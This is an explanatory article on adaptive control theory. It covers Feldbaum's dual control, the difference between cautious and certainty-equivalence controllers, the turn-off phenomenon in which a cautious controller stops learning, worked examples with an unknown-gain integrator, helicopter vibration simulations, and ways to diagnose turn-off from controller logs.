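# Cautious control, the turn-off phenomenon and approximate dual controllers

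## Controlling a system while learning how it responds

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that deals with systems whose behaviour the designer knows only in part. An adaptive controller steers the system and uses the same measurements to estimate how the system responds. These two tasks can interfere with each other. A controller that relies on a poor estimate may make large changes in the wrong direction. A cautious controller, which allows for the uncertainty in its estimate, makes only small changes. These produce measurements that contain little information about the system, so the estimate can stay poor for a long time. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. Dual control, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed in 1960, treats steering and learning as a single optimisation problem. Computers can solve that problem only for very small systems,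 and much of the later literature consists of approximations to it.

### A plant with an unknown gain

The plant is the system being controlled, such as a ship or a paper machine. The controller sets the plant's input, u, and measures its output, y. On a ship, the input might be the rudder angle and the output the heading. Wind and waves also change the heading in ways the controller cannot predict, and control theory calls such disturbances noise. With feedback, the controller uses the outputs measured so far to choose each new input.

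Much of the difficulty already appears in a plant with one unknown number:

y(t+1) = y(t) + b u(t) + e(t)

Here t counts time steps, and e(t) is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance 1, independent from one step to the next. The gain b, which the controller does not know, determines how strongly and in which direction the output responds to the input. Even the sign of a gain can be unknown in practice. Near the top of an efficiency curve, for instance, more input can either raise or lower the output. The target is y = 0, and the output is now y = 1. Engineers call this plant an integrator because its output keeps its value until something changes it. Karl Johan Åström of Lund University and A. Helmersson computed the optimal controller for this plant in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986), and Åström discussed it again in *Adaptive Control* (2018), a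 lecture on the history of the field.

The usual measure for comparing controllers is a quadratic cost, here the expected sum of y² over all the steps of the task, so an error of 2 counts four times as much as an error of 1. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, gives a commercial reason for caring about variance. A manufacturer has to aim some way inside the limit at which customers reject a batch. The less the product varies, the closer to the limit the manufacturer can aim, which may save raw material or energy.

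A controller given the value of b would set u = −y/b. This cancels the present error and leaves only the noise, so the expected y² is 1 at each step. No controller can do better, because e(t) cannot be predicted. With no control, the noise would accumulate, and the expected y² would be 2 after one step, 3 after two, and so on. Over thirty steps, the expected y² adds up to 30 with the first controller and 495 with no control. A good controller that starts without the value of b should have a total between these two.

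### What a measurement reveals about the gain

Suppose that before the next measurement the controller's belief about b is a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 1. The mean is the estimate, b̂, and the variance is the parameter variance, P. The standard deviation is ten times the estimate, so the belief includes a 46 per cent chance that b is negative.

The controller now applies an input u and sees the output change by b u + e. A large u makes the first term stand out from the noise. For normal distributions Bayes's rule gives an exact update:

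K = P u / (1 + P u²)

new b̂ = b̂ + K [y(t+1) − y(t) − b̂ u]

new P = P / (1 + P u²)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the actual change and the change predicted from the old estimate. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) use the same equations for an even simpler plant, y = θu + e. Subtracting the old output from the new reduces the integrator to this form.

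With u = −1, the controller predicts that the output will fall from 1 to 0.9. If it rises to 1.4 instead, the prediction error is 0.5. Since K is −0.5, this one ordinary measurement moves the estimate from 0.1 to −0.15, reversing its sign, and P drops from 1 to 0.5.

The new P depends on u but not on the output that follows, so the controller can compute in advance how much an input will reduce its uncertainty, though not which way the estimate will move. Each step increases 1/P by exactly u². One input of size 1 raises 1/P from 1 to 2, while inputs of size 0.1 need a hundred steps to do the same. When u = 0, the gain drops out of the plant equation, so the output varies only because of noise, and P stays the same no matter how many outputs the controller observes.

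In many plants the gain also changes with time, through wear or a change of raw material. The simplest model of this is a random walk, in which b receives an independent random increment of variance q at each step. The update then becomes

new P = P / (1 + P u²) + q

and an idle controller loses ground. With q = 0.05, twenty steps at u = 0 raise P from 1 to 2. Merely to hold P at 1 the controller needs an input of about 0.23 in size at every step. Feldbaum (1962), in *On optimal control of Markov processes*, described the same competition in words: the optimal device stores new information about the plant while its old information degrades. The random walk is a convenient fiction, all the same. Åström objected in 1975 that it assumes parameters which vary at random but whose statistics the designer somehow knows, "not a very realistic situation" in practice.

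Real plants have several unknowns. In a common model, the next output is a weighted sum of recent outputs and inputs, with unknown weights. The estimates of these weights form a vector θ̂, the recent data form a vector φ, and P becomes a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each estimate is and how the errors in different estimates are correlated. The standard way to update θ̂ and P is recursive least squares, which Ritschel (2026) sets out step by step in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a course at the Technical University of Denmark. The controller predicts the output as φᵀθ̂ and records the prediction error ε. It computes s = 1 + φᵀPφ and K = Pφ/s, then adds Kε to θ̂ and subtracts sKKᵀ from P. With a single parameter and φ = u, this is the update above. The method is recursive because each measurement corrects the previous estimate, so the controller need not store old data.

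In the matrix form, which *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) also uses, each measurement gives direct information about only one combination of the parameters, the one given by φ. This complication does not arise with a single parameter. Suppose the plant is y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t), with a and b both unknown, and the controller always applies u = −k y with the same k. The output then depends on a and b only through a − bk, so no amount of data will separate them. Separating them requires the input to vary in some other way. Engineers use the term excitation for variation that makes it possible to estimate the parameters from the data.

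### Certainty equivalence as a design rule

The easiest way to get from an estimate to an input is to ignore P. A certainty-equivalence controller takes the formula that would be right if the parameters were known and puts the current estimates into it. For the integrator the formula is u = −y/b̂, and with y = 1 and b̂ = 0.1 it gives

u = −1 / 0.1 = −10

Leaving noise aside, this input brings the output exactly to the target if b is 0.1. If b is −0.9, one standard deviation below the estimate, the output jumps from 1 to 10, and if b is 1.1, it jumps to −10. The input brings the output nearer to the target only if b lies between 0 and 0.2, which has a probability of 8 per cent under the current belief. The expected y² at the next step is 101, compared with 2 if the controller does nothing.

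Although certainty equivalence can fail badly, it is exactly optimal in the standard linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem (a linear plant with known coefficients, a quadratic cost and normal noise). The controller in that problem knows how the plant responds but is uncertain about its present state. Certainty equivalence is optimal there because, as Tse (1974) points out in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, the error covariances do not depend on the control, so no choice of input can improve what the controller will know later. Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom generalized this result, showing that under certain assumptions about the model and the cost, certainty equivalence is optimal if past inputs do not affect the distribution of the estimation error. They also argued that the converse holds, but Wang and colleagues recount that Derpich and Yüksel later found a mistake in that part of the argument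 and produced a counterexample.

The integrator fails the condition because P/(1 + P u²) depends on u. The input has a dual effect, meaning it changes both the plant's state and the accuracy of later estimates. When an unknown coefficient multiplies the input, certainty equivalence is no longer a theorem. Ritschel tells students that adaptive control assumes the principle for convenience, with no guarantee of optimality.

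Certainty-equivalence control often works anyway. In the 1970s, self-tuning regulators, which combine it with recursive estimation, ran on paper machines, a supertanker's autopilot and an ore crusher, whose power Åström reports rose from 170 to 200 kW. In plants like these the parameters are constant or nearly so, so P soon becomes small relative to b̂² and ignoring it does little harm. The designer also tends to know more at the start than the integrator's controller does. For example, a classical convergence theorem for self-tuning regulators, by Goodwin and colleagues, assumes that the sign of the leading gain is known. In the integrator, P is a hundred times b̂² and the gain is almost as likely to be negative as positive.

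### Feldbaum's problem

Feldbaum worked at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow, which has since been renamed. According to *Alexander A. Feldbaum*, a biography by the institute, he set up a laboratory there for search and self-adjusting systems, which built automatic optimisers, machines that search for a plant's best setting. *Dual control theory. I* (September 1960) compared the problems of communication theory and automatic control, introduced the idea of dual control, and posed the problem of designing a closed-loop system that is optimal in the statistical sense. *Dual control theory. II* (November 1960) gave the general algorithm. *Theory of dual control* (1961) worked through two cases. One was the stabilisation of a linear plant with mean-square error as the measure of quality, the same kind of criterion as the integrator's.

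The controller in Feldbaum's problem has two tasks. It must direct the plant towards the target, and it must investigate the plant so as to direct it better later. Feldbaum (1964), in *On a class of dual control learning systems*, speaks of combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive ones. The difficulty is that the controller has only one input with which to do both. For the integrator, the expected y² at the next step is (1 + 0.1u)² + u² + 1. The first term is the error that the estimate predicts, the second comes from not knowing b, and the third is the noise. Setting this beside the variance update shows the conflict in numbers:

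| Input u | Expected y² at the next step | P after the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.1 | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| −1 | 2.81 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 10.49 | 0.10 |
| −10 | 101.00 | 0.01 |

The inputs that do best at the next step leave the estimate of b almost as uncertain as before. The input in the bottom row is a very poor choice for a task that ends at the next step. Over thirty steps, however, its total may well be lower than the idle controller's 495, because a controller that knows b to within about 0.1 can usually hold the output near zero for the other twenty-nine. An input between the extremes would probably do better. Choosing an input partly for the information it will yield is called probing, and how much of it to do depends on how long the task lasts.

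Feldbaum's formulation settles the amount by requiring the controller to minimise the expected sum of y² over the whole task. The controller may use all past inputs and outputs. Information counts in this sum only through the later errors it prevents. For the integrator, three numbers, y, b̂ and P, summarise the whole history and together form the belief state (called the hyperstate in older papers). Richard Bellman's equation is then solved backwards from the end of the task and gives the best input for every belief state. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, a survey with the same title as Tse's paper, calls this solution straightforward to characterise but numerically demanding.

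Most of the literature compares three controllers. The certainty-equivalence controller ignores P. The cautious controller takes P into account but chooses the input that minimises expected y² at the next step only. Here that input is about −0.1, a hundredth of the certainty-equivalence input. The optimal dual controller minimises the loss over the whole task, taking into account what can be learned from each input. When one step is left, it chooses the same input as the cautious controller, because there is no later step at which to use the information.

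All three controllers learn by updating their estimates after every measurement, but they differ in whether that learning is what Tse called "accidental" or "deliberate". A controller with passive learning uses every past measurement but chooses its input as though no more were coming, so anything it learns is a by-product of control. When the estimated gain is small, certainty equivalence learns a great deal because it applies enormous inputs, while the cautious controller learns almost nothing. A controller with active learning also takes future measurements into account when choosing its current input. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) approximated the dual controller for an integrator whose gain varies with time and found that it performed much better than either passive controller.

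## Deriving a cautious controller

The cautious input of about −0.1 in the running example minimises the expected squared output at the next step. The derivation, as in Ritschel's course, starts from the identity that the expected square of an uncertain quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance.

For the integrator, the next output is y + b u + e. The noise has mean zero, so the mean of this sum is y + b̂u. The controller has already measured y and chooses u itself, so only b and e contribute to the variance. Since b has variance P, the product b u has variance P u², and the independent noise adds 1. The expected squared output is therefore

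E[y(t+1)²] = (y + b̂u)² + P u² + 1

A certainty-equivalence controller sets (y + b̂u)² to zero and ignores P u². A cautious controller minimises the whole expression. Collecting the powers of u gives

E[y(t+1)²] = (b̂² + P) u² + 2 b̂ y u + y² + 1

This is a parabola in u that opens upwards. Its slope, 2(b̂² + P)u + 2b̂y, is zero at

u = −b̂ y / (b̂² + P)

and at that input the expected squared output is y² P/(b̂² + P) + 1. The 1 for the noise stays in the cost whatever the controller does, so it has no influence on the choice of input.

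With y = 1, b̂ = 0.1 and P = 1, the cautious input is −0.1/1.01, or about −0.099. Excluding noise, the expected squared output is 0.990, compared with 1 for no input and 100 for the certainty-equivalence input of −10. The reduction relative to no input is only 1 per cent, but little more is possible in one step with such a poor estimate. The expected squared output is a parabola in the input, symmetrical about −0.099, so only inputs between 0 and −0.198 do better than no input.

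### The shrinkage factor

The cautious input is also the certainty-equivalence input multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1:

u = (−y/b̂) × b̂²/(b̂² + P)

The factor depends on the size of the standard deviation relative to the estimate. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the estimate, the factor is 0.99 and caution makes almost no difference. If the two are equal, the factor is one half. In the running example, the standard deviation is ten times the estimate and the factor is 0.0099. The factor is also the share of y² that the cautious input removes on average.

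In every row of the table, b̂ is 0.1 and y is 1, so the certainty-equivalence input is −10. Both costs leave out the noise.

| P | Shrinkage factor | Cautious input | Expected y², cautious | Expected y², certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | −0.099 | 0.990 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | −0.91 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | −9.1 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

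Certainty equivalence does worse than no action, on average, whenever P exceeds b̂². The cautious controller never does worse on average than no action, because it minimises the expected loss over a set of inputs that includes zero.

Uncertainty about b favours small inputs because an input error of a given size increases the squared output more when the gain is large. Without noise, the squared output is (y + b u)², which equals b²(u + y/b)². The ideal input is −y/b, and the squared output is b² times the square of any deviation from it. The gain could as easily be smaller than the estimate, which would call for a larger input, but the same deviation would then have less effect. Minimizing the average squared output therefore favours the small inputs that suit high-gain plants.

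Caution comes from an unknown coefficient that multiplies the input. It disappears with the loss that Wang and colleagues consider, which is the squared distance between the input and an ideal input that depends linearly on the unknown parameter. Uncertainty then adds only a constant to the expected loss, so the certainty-equivalence input is the best single step. The same happens in the integrator if the gain is known and the unknown parameter is a constant disturbance added to the output.

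Economists reached the same formula from a different problem. A central bank sets an interest rate to steer inflation but has only a noisy estimate of the rate's effect. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, trace the cautious rule to work by Fisher in 1962 and credit Brainard with popularising it in economics in 1967. In their simplest case, the target is 1, the estimated effect is X and its error variance is σ². The cautious action is X/(X² + σ²), and the certainty-equivalent action, which they call the plug-in action, is 1/X.

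They judge the rules by fixing the true effect and averaging the loss over the estimates that a noisy study might produce. By this measure the plug-in rule has infinite expected loss for any nonzero true effect, because estimates close to zero lead to very large actions. When the true effect equals the standard error, the plug-in action has a 30.9 per cent chance of leaving the outcome further from its target than doing nothing would. The cautious action never exceeds 1/(2σ) in size. For the integrator the corresponding limit is |y|/(2√P), so with P = 1 the input is at most half the size of the output, whatever the estimate.

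### Several uncertain parameters

For a model with several unknown weights, write the next output as b u + ψᵀϑ + e, where ψ contains recent outputs and earlier inputs, and ϑ contains their weights. The covariance matrix P supplies the variance of the gain, p_b, and a vector p of covariances between the gain and the other weights. For a target w, the same minimisation gives

u = [b̂ (w − ψᵀϑ̂) − ψᵀp] / (b̂² + p_b)

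Åström derives the law for a target of zero, following Åström and Wittenmark (1971), in *Problems of Identification and Control*. For the plant y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t), with a and b both unknown and target 0, it becomes

u = −(â b̂ + p_ab) y / (b̂² + p_b)

The new element is p_ab, the covariance between the errors in the two estimates. It appears because the variance of a y + b u is p_a y² + 2 p_ab y u + p_b u². The input affects the cross term but not p_a y², so the variance of a has no effect on the control law. If p_ab is positive, then when a is larger than its estimate, b probably is too. When y is also positive, a negative input makes the two errors partly cancel, while a positive input makes them add. The variance is lowest at u = −p_ab y/p_b, which need not be zero.

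The covariance can have a large effect on the input. With â = 1, b̂ = 0.1, p_b = 1 and y = 1, the input is −0.099 if the covariance is zero, −0.59 if it is 0.5, and +0.40 if it is −0.5. In the last case the input has the opposite sign to the certainty-equivalence input. The input can also be larger in magnitude than under certainty equivalence. With â = b̂ = 1, p_b = 0.1 and p_ab = 0.2, it is −1.09, compared with −1. The simple description of caution as shrinkage holds only when the covariance is zero.

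Such covariances are common in plants under feedback, because a long run with u = −k y reveals only the combination c = a − bk. Then p_ab is close to k p_b, and the cautious law reduces to

u = −k y − c b̂ y / (b̂² + p_b)

The controller keeps the feedback it has already used and shrinks only the correction to it. If c is zero, the old feedback already removes the predictable error, and the controller keeps using it even if b remains very uncertain.

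### When the controllers agree

As P approaches zero, the covariance term vanishes and the cautious law becomes the certainty-equivalence law. Ritschel points out that both can still differ from the controller that knows the true parameters, because a small P does not guarantee a correct estimate. For example, suppose the estimation algorithm assumes a constant gain and has settled on 0.1 with a tiny P, but wear has since changed the gain to −0.1. Both controllers apply −10, and the output goes from 1 to 2.

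Conversely, an estimate can be right while P is still large. If b really is 0.1 in the running example, the certainty-equivalence controller happens to pick the ideal input, while the cautious controller applies about a hundredth of it. All three controllers agree only when the estimate is correct and P is near zero. Åström notes that on a plant with constant parameters, the cautious and certainty-equivalence controllers reach the same control law if both converge. Before then, they can behave very differently.

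### Worst-case design and input penalties

Robust control also allows for an imperfect model, but it typically designs for the worst plant in a specified set rather than averaging over a belief. For the integrator, suppose the designer knows only that b lies within some distance d of 0.1 and wants to minimize the worst-case error at the next step, ignoring the noise. If d is greater than 0.1, the set includes gains of both signs. Any nonzero input then increases the error for some of them, so the best input is zero. If d is less than 0.1, the errors at the two ends of the interval balance at u = −10, the certainty-equivalence input. The worst-case input therefore jumps from zero to −10 as d falls below 0.1, while the cautious input grows smoothly in magnitude as P falls.

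Montiel Olea and colleagues find a similar contrast in policy problems. With one instrument and two or more targets, doing nothing is the only rule that minimises worst-case expected loss, since the instrument might improve one outcome only by worsening another. The cautious rule's worst-case loss is at most 10.4 per cent higher, and it does much better than inaction when the estimates are informative. Worst-case design can also call for more action than certainty equivalence. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts aggressive robust policy rules with Brainard's weaker response, and notes that whether robustness strengthens or weakens the response depends on how the designer specifies the uncertainty.

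Caution does not guarantee stability either. Rathouský (2014), in *Active Adaptive Control*, gives the example of an unstable plant with a = 4, known exactly, and a gain with estimate 1 and variance 2. The cautious feedback is u = −1.33y. If the gain is 1, each step multiplies the output by 2.67. This feedback stabilises the plant only for gains between 2.25 and 3.75, an interval that does not contain the estimate. Certainty equivalence stabilises it for gains between 0.75 and 1.25. Under the stated belief, the probability of a stable loop is about 16 per cent with cautious control and 14 per cent with certainty equivalence. Rathouský also shows a case with a larger variance in which cautious control is the less likely of the two to stabilise the plant. These comparisons hold the belief fixed, whereas an adaptive controller would revise it after every measurement.

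A penalty on input size is easier to confuse with caution, because the algebra is almost the same. Many designers add a term U u² to the cost to represent fuel, wear or some other expense of acting. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, derive the cautious law with such a penalty. For the integrator it is

u = −b̂ y / (b̂² + P + U)

At any one step, a variance P of 1 and a penalty U of 1 reduce the input equally. As the controller learns, however, P falls while U stays where the designer set it. With U = 1 and a gain known to be exactly 0.1, the controller would still apply only −0.099, although −10 would bring the output to the target. A fixed penalty on u² also cannot reproduce the covariance term, which can increase the input or reverse its sign. Rathouský shows that certainty-equivalence control can imitate cautious control if the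 designer adjusts the cost function suitably.

### One step and several

With one step left, the cautious law is optimal because only the next cost matters. With two steps left, the first input also affects the cost of the second. The lowest expected cost at the last step is y² P/(b̂² + P) + 1, where y, b̂ and P have the values they take after the first measurement. A larger first input lowers this P, but the one-step cost doesn't include that benefit, which is why a cautious controller can stop learning. Klenske and Hennig estimated the two-step cost for a similar plant by sampling. In their example, it was lowest at inputs on either side of zero, so applying some input was better than applying none, even though the right direction was unknown.

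Adding more steps to the cautious calculation does not add this benefit. Rathouský explains that multi-step cautious designs assume that the estimates and variances will stay constant, and that the parameter errors at different steps are independent. In effect, they treat the gain as a new draw from the same distribution at every step. For the integrator, this assumption gives the same input as before, however long the horizon. Open-loop optimal feedback, a related scheme, also ignores future measurements when it plans.

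Treating b as if it were drawn afresh at each step also makes the future look safer than it is. If b did vary this way, the feedback u = −0.099y would reduce the expected square of an initial error by about 1 per cent per step. But a real gain is more likely to stay constant. If b is −0.9, the same feedback multiplies the error by 1.09 at every step and doubles it in about eight steps. The error grows for any negative b, so the expected loss from keeping this feedback over an unlimited horizon is infinite.

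## Recognising when a cautious controller has stopped learning

The feedback u = −0.099y is disastrous over a long horizon only if the controller keeps it. If P falls as measurements come in, the inputs grow towards the size the plant needs. In turn-off, P doesn't fall, because a large P makes the cautious input small and a small input yields little information about the gain. If the gain also drifts, P rises and the next input tends to be smaller still.

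### The input that holds P steady

If the gain drifts with variance q per step, P holds steady when the measurement removes exactly as much variance as the drift adds. Setting P/(1 + P u²) + q equal to P gives

(P − q)(1 + P u²) = P

u² = q / (P(P − q))

With P = 1 and q = 0.02, an input of size 0.143 holds P constant. A larger input lowers P, and a smaller one lets it rise. The cautious input at y = 1 has a size of only 0.099, so P rises to 1.01 in one step. If the output stayed at 1 and the estimate at 0.1, P would reach 2 after about a hundred steps, and the input would have halved by then.

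Bar-Shalom's *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (1985) reprints a faster example from a 1984 paper written with Molusis and Mookerjee. The output is a known constant, 1, plus b u and noise. The estimate of the gain b is 0.05, with variance P = 0.5, and drift adds 0.1 to P at each step. The cautious input is about −0.1, and P rises to 0.575 in one step. An input of −0.6 would have lowered it to 0.28.

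The loop is less of a runaway than it first appears. As P grows, the input needed to hold it steady also shrinks, because a given input removes more variance when there is more to remove. For large P, both this input and the cautious input are roughly proportional to 1/P. The variance that one measurement removes is P²u²/(1 + P u²), and for the cautious input in the integrator this can never exceed b̂²y². P can therefore fall only if

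|y| > √q / |b̂|

whatever the value of P. In the running example the right-hand side is 1.41, and the exact threshold at P = 1 is 1.44.

Perfect control of the integrator would leave only the noise, with an average y² of 1, but the condition requires y² to exceed 2. As long as the estimate stays near 0.1, a cautious controller that starts with a small P will therefore lose information on average, because it controls well.

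### How an integrator escapes

Without effective control, the integrator's output drifts, and once |y| passes about 1.44, the cautious input is again large enough to lower P. From y = 1, the chance of passing that threshold at the next step is about one in three.

Just beyond the threshold, however, the controller learns very little. At |y| = 1.5, one measurement lowers P from 1 to 0.998. At |y| = 10, the input has magnitude 0.99, and one measurement lowers P to 0.53. The controller can then bring the output back, but it has learned enough to do so only because the error became large. If the gain is still small, the return to small outputs causes the controller to lose information again.

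The threshold also changes with the estimate, sometimes sharply. Suppose the controller applies −0.099 at y = 1, predicts an output of 0.99 and measures 1.99, which takes a disturbance of only one standard deviation. The update reduces the estimate from 0.1 to 0.002 and raises the threshold to about 73. The next input is only 0.004 in size, although the output is now about twice as far from the target.

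The output will probably not have to drift that far. When P is much larger than b̂², a prediction error ε changes the estimate by roughly −b̂yε, so the corrections grow with y. At y = 10, an ordinary error of 1 changes the estimate by about ten times the estimate's current size. The controller therefore tends to escape when noise pushes the estimate away from zero, possibly with the wrong sign, before it has learned much about the gain.

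If the estimate of the gain b is exactly zero, the cautious controller stays turned off. Its input is zero for every y, so the measurement contains no information about b, and the estimate stays at zero while P rises by q at each step. Noise is very unlikely to produce an exact zero, but a designer who does not know the sign of the gain might well choose zero as the starting estimate. If the plant has other unknown coefficients, a non-zero covariance between one of them and the gain can still produce an input.

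### Stable plants

If the integrator is replaced by a stable plant, y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + b u(t) + e(t), with the coefficient 0.5 known, half of any error disappears by itself at each step. The cautious input is therefore half as large as before, and the threshold doubles to 2.89. With no control, the output has a standard deviation of 1.15 and passes the threshold about 1 per cent of the time, too seldom to stop P from rising.

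The damage is smaller than in the integrator because the idle plant's output variance is 1.33 and perfect control would only reduce it to 1. For the same reason, turn-off in a stable plant can go unnoticed for a long time.

The closer the coefficient is to 1, the further the idle output wanders and the more the controller learns from correcting it. With b̂ = 0.1 and q = 0.02, the average information gain balances the drift when the coefficient is about 0.82. In an unstable plant, errors grow by themselves and soon force larger inputs, unless the estimate is exactly zero.

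### Conditions that favour turn-off

The threshold depends directly on two of the usual conditions, a drifting gain and a gain near zero. For the integrator with P = 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, P falls only when the output is further from its target than the distance in the table.

| Estimate b̂ | q = 0.001 | q = 0.02 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.44 | 3.37 |
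| 0.01 | 3.16 | 14.3 | 33.3 |

Cases in the bottom row often arise because the sign of the gain is unknown. If positive and negative values are almost equally likely, the estimate lies near zero even though the gain may be large. A gain that changes sign during operation also passes near zero, and may then move well away from it while the controller is idle. In the running example, a hundred idle steps raise P from 1 to 3, and by then the gain is more likely than not to exceed 1 in size. With a known gain of that size, control would be easy, but the cautious controller's estimate is still near 0.1.

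The controller also learns less when the reference signal seldom changes. If the reference moves from 0 to 10 while y = 0, the cautious input is 0.99 and P falls from 1 to 0.53. In a plant that makes the same product for weeks, the reference stays constant and the controller can learn only from its responses to disturbances.

A cautious controller can stop learning even when the gain is constant. When q = 0, P cannot rise, but it can fall very slowly. In the running example, if the estimate drops to 0.002 and stays there with y near 1, halving P takes more than 100,000 steps.

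The 1984 paper also compares the cautious controller with a dual controller in 100 simulated runs of 40 steps, using the plant with the known constant. When the gain varied randomly, the average cost was about a fifth higher with the cautious controller than with the dual one (0.623 against 0.514). When the gain was constant and close to zero, it was about two and a half times as high (0.359 against 0.142). The difference is probably larger with a constant gain because knowledge of that gain stays useful, so failing to acquire it does more harm. When the measurement noise variance was reduced to a tenth, the constant-gain costs were 0.109 with the cautious controller and 0.069 with the dual one.

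### From turn-off to escape in the literature

Later authors trace the observation to *Optimization of Stochastic Systems* (1967), a textbook by Masanao Aoki. Wittenmark devoted a Lund report to the problem, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971), the same year he and Åström published the cautious law for several unknown parameters. Hughes and Jacobs covered escape from turn-off as well as turn-off itself in *Turn-off, Escape and Probing in Non-linear Stochastic Control* (1974).

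Despite these problems, engineers did not dismiss cautious control. In *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator*, Sternby (1978) described it as easy to derive and apparently good in many cases, but with turn-off as a serious drawback.

### Helicopter vibration with constant parameters

A group at the University of Connecticut studied turn-off in helicopter vibration control. A helicopter's rotor shakes the airframe at multiples of its rotation rate. Higher harmonic control moves the blades at these frequencies to cancel part of the unsteady air loads. The controller has to learn how its inputs affect the vibration.

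*Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) reports simulations of a simplified linear model with constant but unknown parameters. The cautious controller turned off in many instances. The paper's dual controller avoided this, and statistical tests favoured it over both the cautious and the certainty-equivalence controllers.

An earlier simulation by the same three researchers, presented in 1982 and reprinted by Bar-Shalom, gives the cost at each step for a model of the same kind. The model has two inputs and two outputs, the force at the rotor hub and the bending moment in a blade. The six unknown constants are the two vibration levels without control and the four gains. Random disturbances and measurement noise each have a standard deviation of about a tenth of the uncontrolled vibration. The new vibration depends only on the current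 inputs, so errors do not accumulate and no drift forces the controller out of turn-off.

The researchers ran each controller 100 times. The dual controller looked two steps ahead. The average costs were as follows.

| Step | Certainty equivalence | Cautious | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.98 | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
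| Total, steps 1 to 10 | 15.17 | 8.43 | 7.43 |

The certainty-equivalence controller's large inputs shook the helicopter violently for two steps, after which it had estimated the gains well enough to hold the cost at 0.13. The researchers considered inputs that large unrealistic, because practical limits on the control would prevent them. The cautious controller avoided the violent start, but at step 10 its cost was still three times what certainty equivalence had reached by step 5. The dual controller's cost was slightly higher than the cautious controller's for the first two steps and lower from the third onwards, and the difference was statistically significant from step 4.

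These averages do not distinguish a controller that learns slowly in every run from one that learns well in most runs and not at all in a few. In the individual runs plotted, all three controllers had almost the same inputs after 20 steps, so the cautious controller had learned in those runs, but late. *Dual adaptive control* (Mookerjee, 1988) lists slow convergence of the estimates as a defect of cautious control in addition to turn-off. With constant parameters, slow convergence and turn-off are hard to tell apart in a short run, because P falls in both.

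The group found similar behaviour elsewhere. In *An investigation of adaptive controllers for helicopter vibration*, Mookerjee, Molusis and Bar-Shalom (1986) simulated nonlinear, slowly varying and constant linear models and reported that cautious control sometimes gave unacceptable vibration. A 1989 paper, summarised in Bar-Shalom's *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (1991), found turn-off and very slow convergence in a plant with dynamics and constant parameters.

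The evidence comes only from simulations, and the researchers who ran the comparisons had also designed the dual controllers. The 1982 model is linear, although the relation between input and vibration in a real helicopter is known to be nonlinear. Still, the model does show that turn-off can occur without parameter drift.

### Reading the logs

An engineer who suspects turn-off needs a record of the output, the input, the estimate, P and the prediction errors. The size of the input alone is a poor guide. With b̂ = 10, P = 0.01 and y = 1, the cautious input is −0.1, almost the same as in the running example, but it removes nearly the whole error because the gain is large and well known. The shrinkage factor b̂²/(b̂² + P) distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.9999 for this controller and 0.0099 in the running example.

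The next quantity to plot is the variance that each measurement removes, P²u²/(1 + P u²), in units where the noise variance is 1. If its average over a long window is below q, the estimate is becoming less certain. With several unknown parameters, the engineer should check the variance of the gain separately, because the total variance can fall as the controller learns the other coefficients while the gain remains as uncertain as before.

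The output provides a check that does not depend on the controller's own P. When control of the integrator is nearly perfect, each output is almost pure noise and has little correlation with the one before. In turn-off, the output behaves as it would with no control, so the correlation between successive outputs is near 1 for the integrator and about 0.5 for the stable plant above. A few hundred measurements are enough to distinguish 0.5 from zero.

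A turned-off controller can predict well for a long time because its input is close to zero, so small prediction errors don't show that its gain estimate is accurate. For example, if the gain is −0.9 and the estimate is 0.1, the error in the estimate shifts the predicted output by only 0.099 at an input of −0.099, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At that input, it would take about 400 steps for the average prediction error to reach twice its standard error.

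Bursting also starts in a quiet period but looks different afterwards. Many estimators use a forgetting factor, which discounts old data by dividing P by a number slightly below 1 at every step. With a factor of 0.98 and no excitation, P doubles every 34 steps and grows from 1 to 100 in about 230. An input of 0.1 and an ordinary prediction error of −1 then move the estimate by about −5. If the true gain is 1 and the estimate was correct, the estimate is now about −4. A certainty-equivalence controller treats this estimate as true and pushes the integrator's output away from the target, so each error is a quarter larger than the last, apart from noise. The growing inputs excite the plant, the estimate recovers and the output settles, until P grows again in the next quiet period.

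Turn-off and bursting both begin with too little excitation, and P can grow in both, but only a cautious controller responds to a large P with smaller inputs. One can also follow the other, since an integrator's escape from turn-off may appear in the log as a sudden burst of activity. The Connecticut group mentioned turn-off and bursts together as problems its dual controller avoided.

| Log entry | Turn-off | Quiet because control is good | Bursting |
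|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Small while the output is off target | Small because little correction is needed | Small for a long time, then suddenly large |
| P compared with b̂² | Large | Small | Grows during the quiet period, falls in the burst |
| Prediction errors | Ordinary | Ordinary | Large during the burst |
| Output | Behaves as if uncontrolled | Little correlation between steps | Brief, large excursion |

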